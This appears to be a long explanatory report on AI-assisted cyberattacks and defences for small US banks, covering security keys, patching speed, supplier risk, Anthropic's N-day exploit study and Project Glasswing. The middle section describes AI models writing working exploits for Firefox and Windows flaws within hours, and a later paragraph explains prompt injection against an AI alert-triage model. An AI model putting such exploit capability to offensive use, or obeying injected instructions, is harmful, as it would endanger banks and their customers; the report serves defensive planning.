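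Small banks also didn't have to wait for access to one particular model. FS-ISAC's *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) advised financial firms to "Fight AI with AI and use what you can get". By the time Bowman spoke, other companies had also released models that were good at hacking, so that access mattered less than it had in April.

### What bankers want from suppliers and regulators

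ICBA's *Core Processor Advocacy* asks banks' suppliers to share their plans for responding to incidents and keeping services running, and to protect customers' information better. It also asks for fair contracts with clear fees, and for banks to have unrestricted access to their own customers' data.

ICBA's readiness guide turns this into questions for a bank's core processor, online banking provider and main technology partners. According to Dortch, the bank should ask whether AI features are already running in its systems, whether the supplier will tell it before switching on more, and how the supplier is responding to the new AI models' hacking capabilities. The guide also covers "fourth-party risk", the risk from a supplier's own suppliers.

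A supplier can answer such questions with reassuring marketing. That would be harder if the bank asked for a number, such as how many days the supplier took to repair its last ten serious flaws. A small bank has little power to insist on an answer, but several hundred asking the same question through their trade association would have more.

Bankers mainly want regulators to show restraint towards them. In *Recommendations for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a May letter to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, ICBA asked for policy in proportion to risk, better coordination between industries and no undue burden on small institutions. TCM Bank's *Getting to the Core of Innovation* shows that ICBA's president, Rebeca Romero Rainey, has also asked for clearer and faster guidance, though she was discussing innovation in general.

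ICBA's fullest statement is *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a July 22 letter about the Financial Stability Board's draft report on AI. It explains that many community banks will never choose an AI system. Instead, their core provider or security firm will add AI to a product they already use, and they will "inherit AI-related risks" without being able to inspect the model or the data behind it. ICBA's main conclusions are that regulators shouldn't require a separate approval process for every AI feature and should let small banks rely, within reason, on qualified suppliers and independent assessments.

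The argument for relying on others is strong for testing. A small bank can't examine a model it has no access to, and 500 banks running the same checks on the same product would be wasteful. But every bank may rely on the supplier's word, or on an assessor the supplier pays, leaving nobody independent to look closely. "Reasonable reliance" works only if someone with real power inspects the supplier. Federal regulators have that power and said in September that they planned to use it more.

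ICBA opposed extra AI requirements for banks, while the executives in Ni's August report wanted regulatory standards to address the added risk from AI. These positions are consistent if the standards apply to suppliers. Banks would prefer that the rules apply to someone else, but that is reasonable here because the suppliers control the systems.

Bowman and ICBA agreed that supervision should fit the size of the bank and that boards should be involved. Dortch recommended that boards discuss AI risk, starting with security, and keep a record of the discussion. She also wrote, eight weeks before the Denver speech, that community banks "don't need regulators to tell them AI security belongs on the agenda". Many bankers in the audience may have felt the same about Bowman's list. They knew they should install patches faster, but they lacked staff and cooperative suppliers.

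### How much of the advice a bank can follow

The imaginary bank rents its core system and online banking, but owns its laptops, a few servers and its remote-access device. It can do part of the work for each of Bowman's requests itself.

| Bowman's request | What the bank can do | What its suppliers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date inventory | List its own machines, programs, accounts and suppliers | Disclose which AI features and outside firms their products use |
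| Phishing-resistant authentication | Require it for email, remote access and administrators | Support it in the core system and online banking |
| Tighter access | Close old accounts and remove permissions that staff don't need | Limit what their own employees can reach |
| Finding and repairing flaws | Patch the machines it owns | Patch the rented systems and give early warning of serious flaws |
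| Active board and managers | Set priorities, pay for staff and rehearse an attack | Answer the board's questions and join the rehearsal |

The middle column is more useful than it may look, because the bank can do a lot about stolen passwords and flaws in its remote-access device without anyone's permission. Bowman's advice covers these two entry points best. If attackers come through a supplier, tight limits on what that supplier can reach may still keep them out of the rest of the network.

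Some banks have less control than this because they also pay an outside firm to manage their laptops and servers. That firm installs the patches, and the bank has to check that it does. An employee can do this without technical expertise by asking for a monthly list of machines that are missing an urgent patch and showing it to the board.

The bank has no such control over the core system. It can't install a patch that its provider hasn't written, or add a stronger login to software that doesn't support one. Staff can press the provider for changes and tell their examiner, but the bank will have the most leverage when its contract comes up for renewal, which may be years away.

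## The four defences she named, and how they hold against AI-assisted attackers

The four measures in Bao's account of the speech work at different points in an attack. Phishing-resistant logins block attackers at sign-in. Tight permissions limit what attackers can do if they get in, and patches fix flaws that would let them bypass the login. An inventory doesn't stop an attack by itself, but the bank needs one to keep track of which machines to patch and secure.

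### Knowing what the bank owns

A useful inventory lists every machine, program and account, with the version of each program, who maintains it, and whether it is reachable from the internet. To build one, IT staff scan the network for everything that responds, compare the results with purchase records, and look into the differences. Machines that turn up only in the scan have often gone unpatched.

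Suppose a software maker announces a serious flaw in its remote-access program. Someone at the $400 million bank can check a current list and find within minutes that two devices run the program, including a spare that one branch still uses. Without the list, the bank would patch the device everyone remembers and leave the spare vulnerable.

The credit bureau Equifax made this kind of mistake in 2017. Its security staff told colleagues to install an urgent patch within 48 hours, but their scans missed a web server that needed it. Two months later, hackers began using that server to steal the records of about 147 million people.

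Attackers could already scan the internet for exposed devices without AI, but an AI agent can also work out what each device is and try the known weaknesses one by one. The day a defender spends looking for affected machines mattered little when attackers needed a month to develop an exploit, but it matters a lot if they need only a day.

CISA (2026) ordered US government agencies in June to identify and tag every device reachable from the public internet, and to confirm the list of exposed addresses every quarter. The order doesn't apply to banks, but a bank with six branches could probably do the same check in an afternoon.

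An inventory usually lists products but not the components inside them. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a small free program for keeping logs that developers had built into thousands of other products. Companies with excellent inventories still had to ask their suppliers which products contained Log4j. The imaginary bank would have to do the same for its core system, where a list of its own machines wouldn't help.

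### Why a security key beats a fake login page

The loan officer's six-digit code didn't protect her from the fake login page, because the code contains no information about where she typed it. The attacker passed the code on to the real site with her password, and because both were correct, the site couldn't distinguish the attacker from her.

A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or works by touching a phone. It replaces the code with a calculation that depends on the address of the website:

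1. When the loan officer registers her key, it creates a pair of linked numbers for the bank's web address. The private number never leaves the key. The public one goes to the bank's site.
2. When she logs in, the site sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. Her browser passes the challenge to the key, together with the address of the page she is actually on.
4. The key looks for a private number registered to that address and uses it to produce a signature, which she approves with a touch.
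5. The site uses the public number to check the signature, and also checks that the signed data contains the right address.

On the fake page, the login fails at the fourth step because the browser reports the fake page's address, and the key has no private number for it. However quickly the attacker passes on the real site's challenge, he gets no signature to send back. The loan officer can't help him by mistake, since she never sees anything she could read out or type. Passkeys, which store the private number on a phone or laptop, work the same way.

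Good evidence for this comes from outside banking. In 2019 Google and researchers at two American universities reported that texted codes had blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks on Google accounts but only 76% of targeted ones, while security keys had blocked all of both. In 2022, attackers sent fake login links to employees of the internet company Cloudflare. Three employees typed in their passwords, but the attackers couldn't get in because Cloudflare required security keys. The same campaign succeeded at Twilio, a communications company.

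AI improves fake messages and lets one criminal hold many convincing conversations at once. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which summarises the phone company's annual data breach study, puts the success rate of fake texts and calls 40% above that of email phishing. None of this affects the key, because its protection doesn't depend on how convincing a message is. Of Bowman's four measures, this one will probably lose the least effectiveness as attackers' AI improves.

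It is also fairly cheap. Two $30 keys for each of 70 employees, one of them a spare, would cost the bank $4,200.

The main weakness is how the bank restores access for an employee who can no longer log in. If the IT department will reset a login over the phone, a criminal with a cloned voice can ask for a reset. Hackers reportedly got into the casino company MGM Resorts in 2023 by phoning its help desk and posing as an employee. A small bank has an advantage because it can require people to come to a branch in person.

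A thief can also wait until the employee has logged in. Websites give the browser a temporary token so that people don't have to log in again on every page, and malicious software on the employee's laptop can copy it. A flaw in the login software may let the thief skip the check entirely. Mythos Preview found some flaws of that kind in April. A key also can't protect a customer who logs in properly and then sends her savings to a fraudster.

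Where a bank requires a second login check matters as much as which kind it uses. In 2014 hackers stole contact details for 76 million households from JPMorgan, reportedly after getting in through a server where the bank had neglected to turn on a second check. New York's financial regulator has called multifactor authentication, meaning any login that takes more than a password, "one of the most potent ways to reduce cyber risk". Its rules required banks to use it by November 2025, according to American Banker's *New York's top banking cop issues warning about AI's security risks*. Bowman's "phishing-resistant" standard was higher, because a bank can use multifactor authentication and still rely on texted codes.

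### Limiting what a stolen login can do

Once the attacker has logged in as the loan officer, he can do whatever she can do. Access control is meant to keep that to a minimum. The bank gives each employee only the permissions the job requires and closes accounts on the day people leave. Administrators use a separate account for administrative work and don't read email with it. The bank also divides its network, so a laptop in a branch can't connect to the backup server.

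The stolen login then opens loan files but not the wire transfer system. To get further, the attacker might look for an administrator's password saved on her laptop or a spreadsheet of passwords in a shared folder. Each additional step takes time and might set off an alarm.

AI agents are good at this kind of search. A human intruder gets tired of reading shared folders, but an agent can read them all and try every password it finds on every machine. Small lapses that used to be unlikely to matter, such as leaving a former employee's account active, have therefore become more dangerous.

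The attacker may also be able to turn an ordinary account into an administrator's account by exploiting a flaw in the laptop's operating system. Anthropic's tests in June showed that AI can do this on Windows. Any limit that the laptop itself enforces therefore depends on how well the laptop is patched. Limits enforced by another machine hold up better. If the wire system requires approval from a second employee with her own security key, an attacker with complete control of the loan officer's laptop still can't send the money.

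Access controls can't prevent misuse of the permissions that employees still need. A loan officer needs to read customer files, so a thief using her login can copy them. At a bank with three IT people, each probably has access to nearly everything because they cover for one another during holidays. The bank can at least keep the IT accounts off everyday laptops and make sure none of them can delete every backup.

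Suppliers' accounts are harder to control. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reported that half of the weak passwords and incorrect permissions found at outside firms took close to eight months to fix. Only 23% of these firms had fully fixed gaps in multifactor authentication on their cloud accounts. A bank can't fix these problems for its suppliers, but it can enable a supplier's login only during scheduled maintenance.

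### What Anthropic's June research found

Security researchers call a flaw an "N-day" when it is already public but some users haven't installed the patch, where N is the number of days since disclosure. Working out the flaw from the patch used to be slow work for a few specialists. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world 59 days after Microsoft's patch. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit.

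These examples come from *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on June 8. Its two experiments measured how much of this work AI models could do alone.

The first used 18 security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. Each model got the source code changes, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the program from before and after the patch. It had no internet access and couldn't see the original bug report. It first had to write something that crashed only the old version, which proved that it had found the right flaw. Then it had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret from a file that web code should never reach.

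Mythos Preview crashed the old version for 14 of the 18 patches, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It wrote working exploits for eight, finishing the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, the best of the company's public models in the test, wrote working exploits for two.

The second, harder experiment covered 21 flaws in the core of Windows that Microsoft had disclosed in January and February, after the models' training data ended. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to work from the finished programs, a rough reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's short public notices. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the flaws, within six hours and for about $2,200. It turned eight into complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, while none of the other models completed any. The slowest of the eight took about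 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. The eight cost $15,700 in total, or roughly $2,000 each.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those, and it wrote a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". This is a concern for banks that use such ratings to decide which patches can wait.

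The results don't mean that anyone could break into a bank within six hours of a patch. The Firefox experiment used one component without the rest of the browser and its further protections. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine, so they would help the attacker only after the loan officer's mistake. Neither experiment covered a remote-access device like the bank's. Xiao and colleagues pointed out that a real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. In each experiment, Mythos Preview failed to exploit more than half of the flaws within three attempts.

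Anthropic was also testing its own models, which it has a commercial interest in presenting as powerful. But the grading was strict. An exploit had to work on the old version of Firefox and fail on the new one, and a separate check reran each Windows exploit on a fresh machine.

There is some evidence that exploits a machine writes in an hour can be reliable, which matters because an attacker may get only one try. In a separate test in May, Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had written an exploit for an old Chrome flaw that worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known exploits for it depended partly on luck.

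The June study is strong evidence that writing the exploit, once the slowest part of the job, can now take hours. Models better at hacking than Mythos Preview came out within three months, so its figures are probably already too low.

### How fast attackers and defenders move in practice

Real attackers have been much slower than Mythos Preview. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, covers 495 flaws that the company added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of the year. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack was 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025.

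In VulnCheck's breakdown of 495 flaws, attackers used 23% on or before the day of publication. They used another 15% within a month, up from about 9% in 2025. They used the remaining 61% later, including 55 flaws that had been public for more than four years.

A bank that reliably installs every patch within 30 days would therefore have been ahead of the first known attack in about three cases out of five. It would have needed to be faster for the 15%, where the effects of AI are most likely to appear first. The figures are limited because they record the first attack that somebody noticed, which may not have been the first, and because they cover a period when very few criminals could have used a model as good as Mythos Preview.

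Most organisations take longer than 30 days to fully patch a flaw. Help Net Security reported that in Verizon's data, which covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, the median time rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations had fully patched only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as exploited by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier.

The median organisation had about 50% more critical flaws to deal with than the year before, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, analysed more than a billion repair records that the security company Qualys had contributed to Verizon's report. The number of unpatched copies of known exploited flaws organisations faced rose from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Organisations fixed more of them in 2025 than ever before, but 35% were still open after four weeks,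 compared with 27% the previous year.

Attackers took advantage of this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reported that software flaws were the entry point for 31% of breaches in the 2026 edition of Verizon's report, up from 20%, while stolen logins fell from 22% to 13%. Flaws were the most common entry point for the first time in 19 editions. Verizon suggested that AI might already be part of the reason. It may be, but the data end in October 2025, months before Mythos, and slow patching of a growing number of flaws would be enough to explain much of the rise.

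### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a software maker publishes a patch on day 0, criminals have a working exploit on day 21, and a bank installs the patch on day 30. The bank is exposed for 9 days.

If AI lets the criminals finish on day 1, the same bank is exposed for 29 days, more than three times as long, even though it patches as quickly as before. If the bank patches on day 3 instead, the exposure drops to 2 days.

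| Bank installs the patch on | Days exposed if the exploit takes 21 days | Days exposed if the exploit takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 43, the median in Verizon's data | 22 | 42 |
| Day 30 | 9 | 29 |
| Day 3 | 0 | 2 |

A bank is exposed from the day an exploit appears until the day it patches, or not at all if it patches first. When exploits took three weeks to appear, a bank that patched in 20 days gained nothing by patching in 10. When they take a day, each day it cuts from its patching time is one less day of exposure, until it patches within a day.

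### What the arithmetic leaves out

**Zero-days.** The example starts when the patch comes out, but attackers may have been using the flaw for weeks by then. Nearly a quarter of the flaws in VulnCheck's data were already being exploited by the day they were published. The bank can't patch these in time, so it has to rely on tightly restricting access, keeping backups and noticing the intruder. AI hasn't obviously made this worse, since the share was higher in 2025, at 29%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* quotes Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, who thought that for now the best models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

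Firefox is open source, so a repair appears in its public code before the new version reaches users. The median delay for the patches that Xiao and colleagues studied was 19 days. With that delay, if an attacker has an exploit one day after the repair becomes public, a bank that installs the new version three days after its release is exposed for 21 days, including 18 before the new version is available. Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly updates to shorten the delay.

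**Testing** matters because a bad update can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at banks. So a careful bank tries a patch on a few machines first. A bank with three IT people might install an urgent patch on their own laptops on day 1, in one branch on day 2 and everywhere else on day 3. This works for laptops, but a server that the tellers depend on may need a full evening of downtime, so its patch has to wait until the bank is closed.

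Even automatic systems leave some machines unpatched for days. Xiao and colleagues noted that Microsoft's service for large customers typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's machines, and forces a restart only on day 11.

**Systems that suppliers run.** A bank can patch its own laptops in three days and still wait two months for its core banking provider to patch, possibly without knowing a patch was needed. In Verizon's data, breaches that involved an outside firm rose 60% in a year and made up 48% of all breaches. In late 2023, ransomware at a single technology firm disrupted about 60 American credit unions, regardless of how well they had patched their own systems.

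Patching a flaw doesn't remove attackers who have already used it to break in. In 2023, attackers who had stolen login tokens through the "Citrix Bleed" flaw could stay connected to patched devices until an administrator ended their sessions. In the most urgent cases, CISA's June order therefore requires agencies to check for signs of a break-in as well as install the patch.

A bank exposed to a flaw for 29 days won't necessarily be attacked. Researchers and companies publish tens of thousands of flaws a year, but VulnCheck found evidence of new exploitation for 495 in six months. The bank should fix a flawed remote-access device on the open internet before a flawed printer in the back office, because leaving the device exposed for 29 days is much more dangerous.

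### Whether the basics are too slow

Abbasi argues that patching by hand has reached its limit. Verizon's report suggested that the data might show a "speed of light", or maximum speed, for any process in which people have to sort the flaws, schedule the work and approve it. Abbasi concludes that more staff and better tools won't close the gap, and that software should find, check and repair most flaws without waiting for a person.

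Qualys has a commercial interest in selling such software, which is a reason for caution about the remedy, but his numbers are hard to dismiss. Even organisations that patch flaws before CISA lists them as exploited are falling behind. They fixed 30% more flaws before listing in 2025 than in 2024, but the share they fixed before listing fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

CISA's June order requires agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws faster and lets less urgent ones wait. It sorts flaws by four criteria: whether the machine faces the internet, whether attackers can automate the exploit, whether the exploit gives them control of the system, and whether anyone is already using it. If all four apply, an agency has three days to fix the flaw. At one large agency CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next regular upgrade, according to CyberScoop's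 *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

If those shares held for a small bank with 300 open flaws, three would be urgent and 180 could wait. Three people can handle that, but not 300 urgent patches. The urgent share may grow, though, since AI makes more exploits easy to automate. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* calls the deadline "extremely aggressive" and notes that it assumes a patch or workaround already exists. When there is none, the bank may have to unplug the device and have staff work from the office for a few days.

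The bank can also automate many updates without buying anything new. Browsers and laptops already update themselves if someone makes sure people restart them. The IT staff can then focus on the servers and the remote-access device, where a mistake could close the branches.

Abbasi's objection applies much less to the other defences. A security key rejects a fake page just as quickly whether a person or an AI agent built it, and an attacker can't use a permission that doesn't exist, however fast the attack. Daniel Lawson of Verizon, which also sells security services, said that the basic principles "remain the most effective defense". Britain's NCSC similarly concluded that good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw this autumn. Evidence from Google and Cloudflare supports this for logins. The evidence for patching is more indirect, because Verizon's figures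 show how break-ins start but don't compare similar organisations that patch at different speeds.

This view is hardest to reconcile with GPT-6.2 Astra's success against Britain's Zero Energy test network, which followed many of the usual recommendations. A bank would be unwise to assume that basic defences will keep out the best models for long.

Still, the model typically needed 15 hours, with no security team watching. In a bank with tight access controls, an attacker who takes that long has many chances to trip an alarm. But somebody has to respond to the alarm, and a bank with three IT people may have nobody on duty between closing and opening the next day, which is about 15 hours.

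## What AI adds to a bank's defences, and the risks it brings inside

Bowman also told the bankers that AI had great potential for defenders. AI software can run all night, so it could monitor the bank's systems through those 15 hours. Banks can also use it to spot fraudulent payments, find flaws in software, and write and test repairs.

### Sorting alerts

Security software raises an alert when something looks odd, such as an employee logging in from two countries within an hour. Most alerts are harmless. An AI model can gather the records related to each alert, including where the employee usually logs in and what the account did next, and compare them with known attacks. It then closes the alert or passes it to a person with a short explanation. Some products can also cut a laptop off from the network without a person's approval.

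Suppose the $400 million bank gets 1,000 alerts a week, two of them from real attacks. A model that flags 95% of real attacks and 5% of harmless alerts would leave the staff about 52 alerts to read, which three people can manage. But the model would also dismiss one real attack in twenty, and probably nobody would look at that alert again.

The evidence for this use is thin. In a trial that Microsoft published in 2024, experienced security analysts were 22% faster and 7% more accurate when they used an AI assistant that the company sells. The trial did not test a model left in charge overnight.

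An attacker can also hide instructions in an email or file in the hope that the model will follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A cautious bank might therefore let the model disconnect a laptop, which an employee can reverse, but not delete accounts or alter records.

A bank this small would most likely rent the service from a security firm that watches many companies and has people on duty overnight. That is probably the most useful AI defence the bank can buy, because its own staff can't cover nights.

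### Spotting fraud

Banks have used machine learning against fraud since the 1990s. A model learns from past payments that the bank has labelled as honest or fraudulent, then scores each new payment. The bank holds payments that score above a certain level. Lowering that level catches more fraud but also delays more honest customers.

Google reported in 2023 that a system it was selling had helped HSBC find two to four times as much suspicious activity while raising 60% fewer alerts. However, the system looked for money laundering rather than cyberattacks.

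Newer language models can also read the emails and call notes around a payment. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May 22, describes how Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The case is encouraging, but Anthropic didn't name the bank or say how many legitimate payments the model had flagged, so it doesn't show how reliably the model detects fraud.

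### Finding flaws and writing repairs

A large bank writes much of its own software and can give a model the source code to search, as Anthropic did in its April tests. Anthropic reported that the technology company Cloudflare had used a model to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and that Cloudflare thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

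To repair a flaw, a model proposes a change to the code, runs the program's existing tests to check that everything still works, and repeats the attack to confirm that it fails. A programmer should still read the change, because the tests may miss a feature that customers rely on, and a repair can block one version of an attack but not another.

The US defence research agency DARPA held a contest in 2025 for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The finalists' programs found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Planted flaws may be easier than natural ones, but the organisers knew the right answers and had no product to sell.

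More recently, companies used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, without having to wait for an outside volunteer.

A small bank can't use AI to search the code of software it rents, and it may not even know which programs its supplier runs. *New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech* (Pape, 2026) cites a survey which found that only 58% of community and midsize banks have the right to audit their IT provider. Four days later, *New York bank regulator says vendor flaw hit its firms* (Pape, 2026) reported that a flaw in IT software had affected some of the companies that New York's financial regulator oversees. The regulator had already warned banks about the flaw. A bank without an audit right can ask whether its supplier searches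 its own code with AI, but it can't check the answer.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7 so that defenders could use Mythos Preview before criminals had anything similar. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

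JPMorgan was the only bank among Project Glasswing's named partners. In June, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reported that Anthropic was expanding the programme, and the Cloud Security Alliance put the expansion at about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Fifth Third, a regional bank hundreds of times the size of the imaginary bank, also received an invitation that month.

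On October 6 Anthropic announced that it would move Glasswing's members into its Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access to the company's strongest models. A small bank could apply, but it would make more sense for its security firm or core provider to do so.

The partners found flaws quickly. After one month they had found more than 10,000 high or critical vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic was also searching over 1,000 open-source projects, and it publishes a running count of what it finds there and what happens next:

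| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Marked as repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| September 8 | 26,153 | 2,298 | 202 |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 5,083 | 217 |

The May figures for reports and repairs come from the Cloud Security Alliance. The later rows use the counts in Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Those rows leave out duplicates and reports that Anthropic withdrew.

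By November, maintainers (the people who look after an open-source program) had repaired about 0.6% of the possible flaws, or 4% of those Anthropic had reported to them. The 4% is the fairer measure of the maintainers' work, since they can't repair flaws they don't know about.

Both percentages are probably too low. Anthropic's public list of findings showed 202 fixes in September, while its dashboard showed 421, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two. By November, VulnCheck had found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and software makers usually publish a vulnerability once they have a fix. The list also seems to leave out partners' work on their own software, such as Mozilla's 271 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) therefore understated what the project had achieved by reporting 217 fixes after seven months.

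The gap is still very large. In May, Anthropic attributed it partly to timing, because maintainers normally get 90 days to prepare a repair before anyone publishes the flaw. By September, that period had passed for all 1,596 flaws reported by May. Even if all 421 repairs on the dashboard were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only about a quarter of them.

A lack of people seems to be the main cause. Before reporting a flaw, Anthropic or a contractor usually reproduces it, reassesses its severity and checks whether a fix already exists. On October 8 the company said it had found over 29,000 candidate flaws and reviewed about 6,000 by hand. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

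Anthropic has since shifted some of the checking to the maintainers. Its new OSS Scanner lets them request a search and sort the results themselves, and the company has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that asked for everything at once. Checking reports can take a lot of work. Poireault reported that the maintainer of curl received 45 from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, he rejected 19 of the first 34, confirmed six as minor and had not yet decided on the other nine.

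Curl is an unusually well-checked program. Across open-source projects, outside security firms or Anthropic had checked 1,752 findings that looked serious by May. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but agreed that only 62.4% were of high or critical severity. Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A bank that let a model set its priorities could waste a lot of time rushing repairs that could wait.

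In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. He was right about the patches in open-source software. His complaint about secrecy is harder to judge, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but the evidence on this was mixed.

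Keeping software flaws secret also carries a risk. In November, Anthropic had about 30,600 findings that it had not yet made public. Many may be duplicates or mistakes, but a thief who stole the list would have a head start in attacking many programs.

### What large banks said about Mythos

Besides JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, BNY had access by the time of its April results. According to S&P Global (2026), eurozone banks still had no access on May 8. The Dutch bank ING was instead working with suppliers in Glasswing to put temporary protections in place. Small American banks have to do roughly the same, though suppliers are more likely to respond to ING.

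In May, Noonan and colleagues reported that JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman had set up secretive teams to work with the model, and that many banks were dealing directly with intelligence agencies. After several weeks of testing, some of the early panic had given way to "a long to-do list".

Jamie Dimon gave "hundreds of people" at JPMorgan as a rough figure, adding "I think". JPMorgan has over 300,000 employees, so several hundred would be roughly 0.1% of them. If the imaginary bank assigned one of its 70 employees to the same work, that would be 1.4% of its staff and a third of its IT department.

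Other executives presented Mythos as part of a longer trend. JPMorgan's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said it had brought more attention to a problem the bank had long been working on. BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, called it an "entirely predictable evolution of the technology". None of these statements included a count of flaws found or repaired. They show that large banks took the model seriously and spent money on it, but not how much safer the banks became.

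### Who gains more

Bankinter's chief financial officer, Jacobo Diaz Garcia, said Mythos was a new tool for attackers and defenders alike. Both can use it, but an attacker needs only the flaws he can exploit, while a defender has to repair many flaws without breaking the program and then get the repairs to everyone who uses it.

Defenders also have large advantages. They have the source code even when it is secret, and can search a program for flaws before releasing it. One good repair can protect millions of users. Anthropic expects defenders to win in the long run because of these advantages, but sees danger in the period when people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly.

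Having an AI model before criminals do helps a defender much less if the defender can't finish repairing the flaws it finds. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and a model can find 80 of them. If the program's maker runs the model first and repairs all 80, a criminal with the same model will find very little. If the maker repairs only eight, the criminal can still find the other 72.

The Glasswing figures suggest that whether AI helps defenders more than attackers depends heavily on who maintains the software. Mozilla owns the Firefox code, pays programmers and can update its users' browsers automatically, so better AI probably helps Mozilla more than it helps attackers. A volunteer project with a queue of unchecked reports is in a much worse position. A spokesperson for the EU's cybersecurity agency told S&P Global that existing ways of disclosing flaws and distributing patches could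 become "structurally inadequate".

Other people may also find a flaw while its report waits in the queue. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. This shows that others can find the same flaw independently even if one company keeps quiet about it, and those others could include criminals.

So far there is little sign that attackers are using the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 published ones. This is reassuring about the published flaws, but it is little evidence about the unpublished ones, for which most users have no fix.

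AI's effect on the imaginary bank's security differs from one system to the next. The bank's browsers and laptops should get safer, because large companies search the code for flaws and send out repairs automatically. Its remote-access device probably gets more dangerous, because the bank has to patch it by hand. The core system could become safer or more dangerous, depending on how quickly the provider repairs it.

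In the near term, attackers probably gain more against a small bank that is slow to patch its own equipment. Even without access to Mythos, such a bank can improve its defences by replacing equipment it patches by hand with products that update automatically, or by paying a competent firm to do the patching.

### The leak at CB Financial

Pape reported in June that a bank employee had uploaded customer data to an unauthorised AI app. The employee worked at Community Bank, a lender in southwestern Pennsylvania and West Virginia. Its parent company, CB Financial Services, has $1.66 billion in assets, about four times as much as the imaginary bank.

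The bank found out on May 5, 2026. The data included names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth, according to CB Financial Services' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator on May 11. Payments, customer accounts and the bank's main computer systems kept working.

The company decided on May 7 that the incident was "material", meaning important enough that investors should know, because of the amount and sensitivity of the data involved. It didn't expect a material effect on its finances. The law firm WSGR described the filing as the first of its kind to result from unauthorised AI use rather than an outside attack.

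By late May the company had not disclosed how many customers were affected or which application the employee had used. It said it was notifying customers, talking to regulators and strengthening its controls, but didn't specify which controls. A small bank without publicly traded shares wouldn't have to make such a filing, so similar leaks may well have happened elsewhere without making the news.

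The financial forecast held up at first. CB Financial Services (2026) reported a second-quarter profit of $4.3 million, up from $3.9 million a year earlier. Spending on contracted services rose by $54,000 because of outsourced information security, though the company didn't link this to the leak. Several law firms had already said they were looking into the case, and the costs of any lawsuits can take longer to appear in the accounts.

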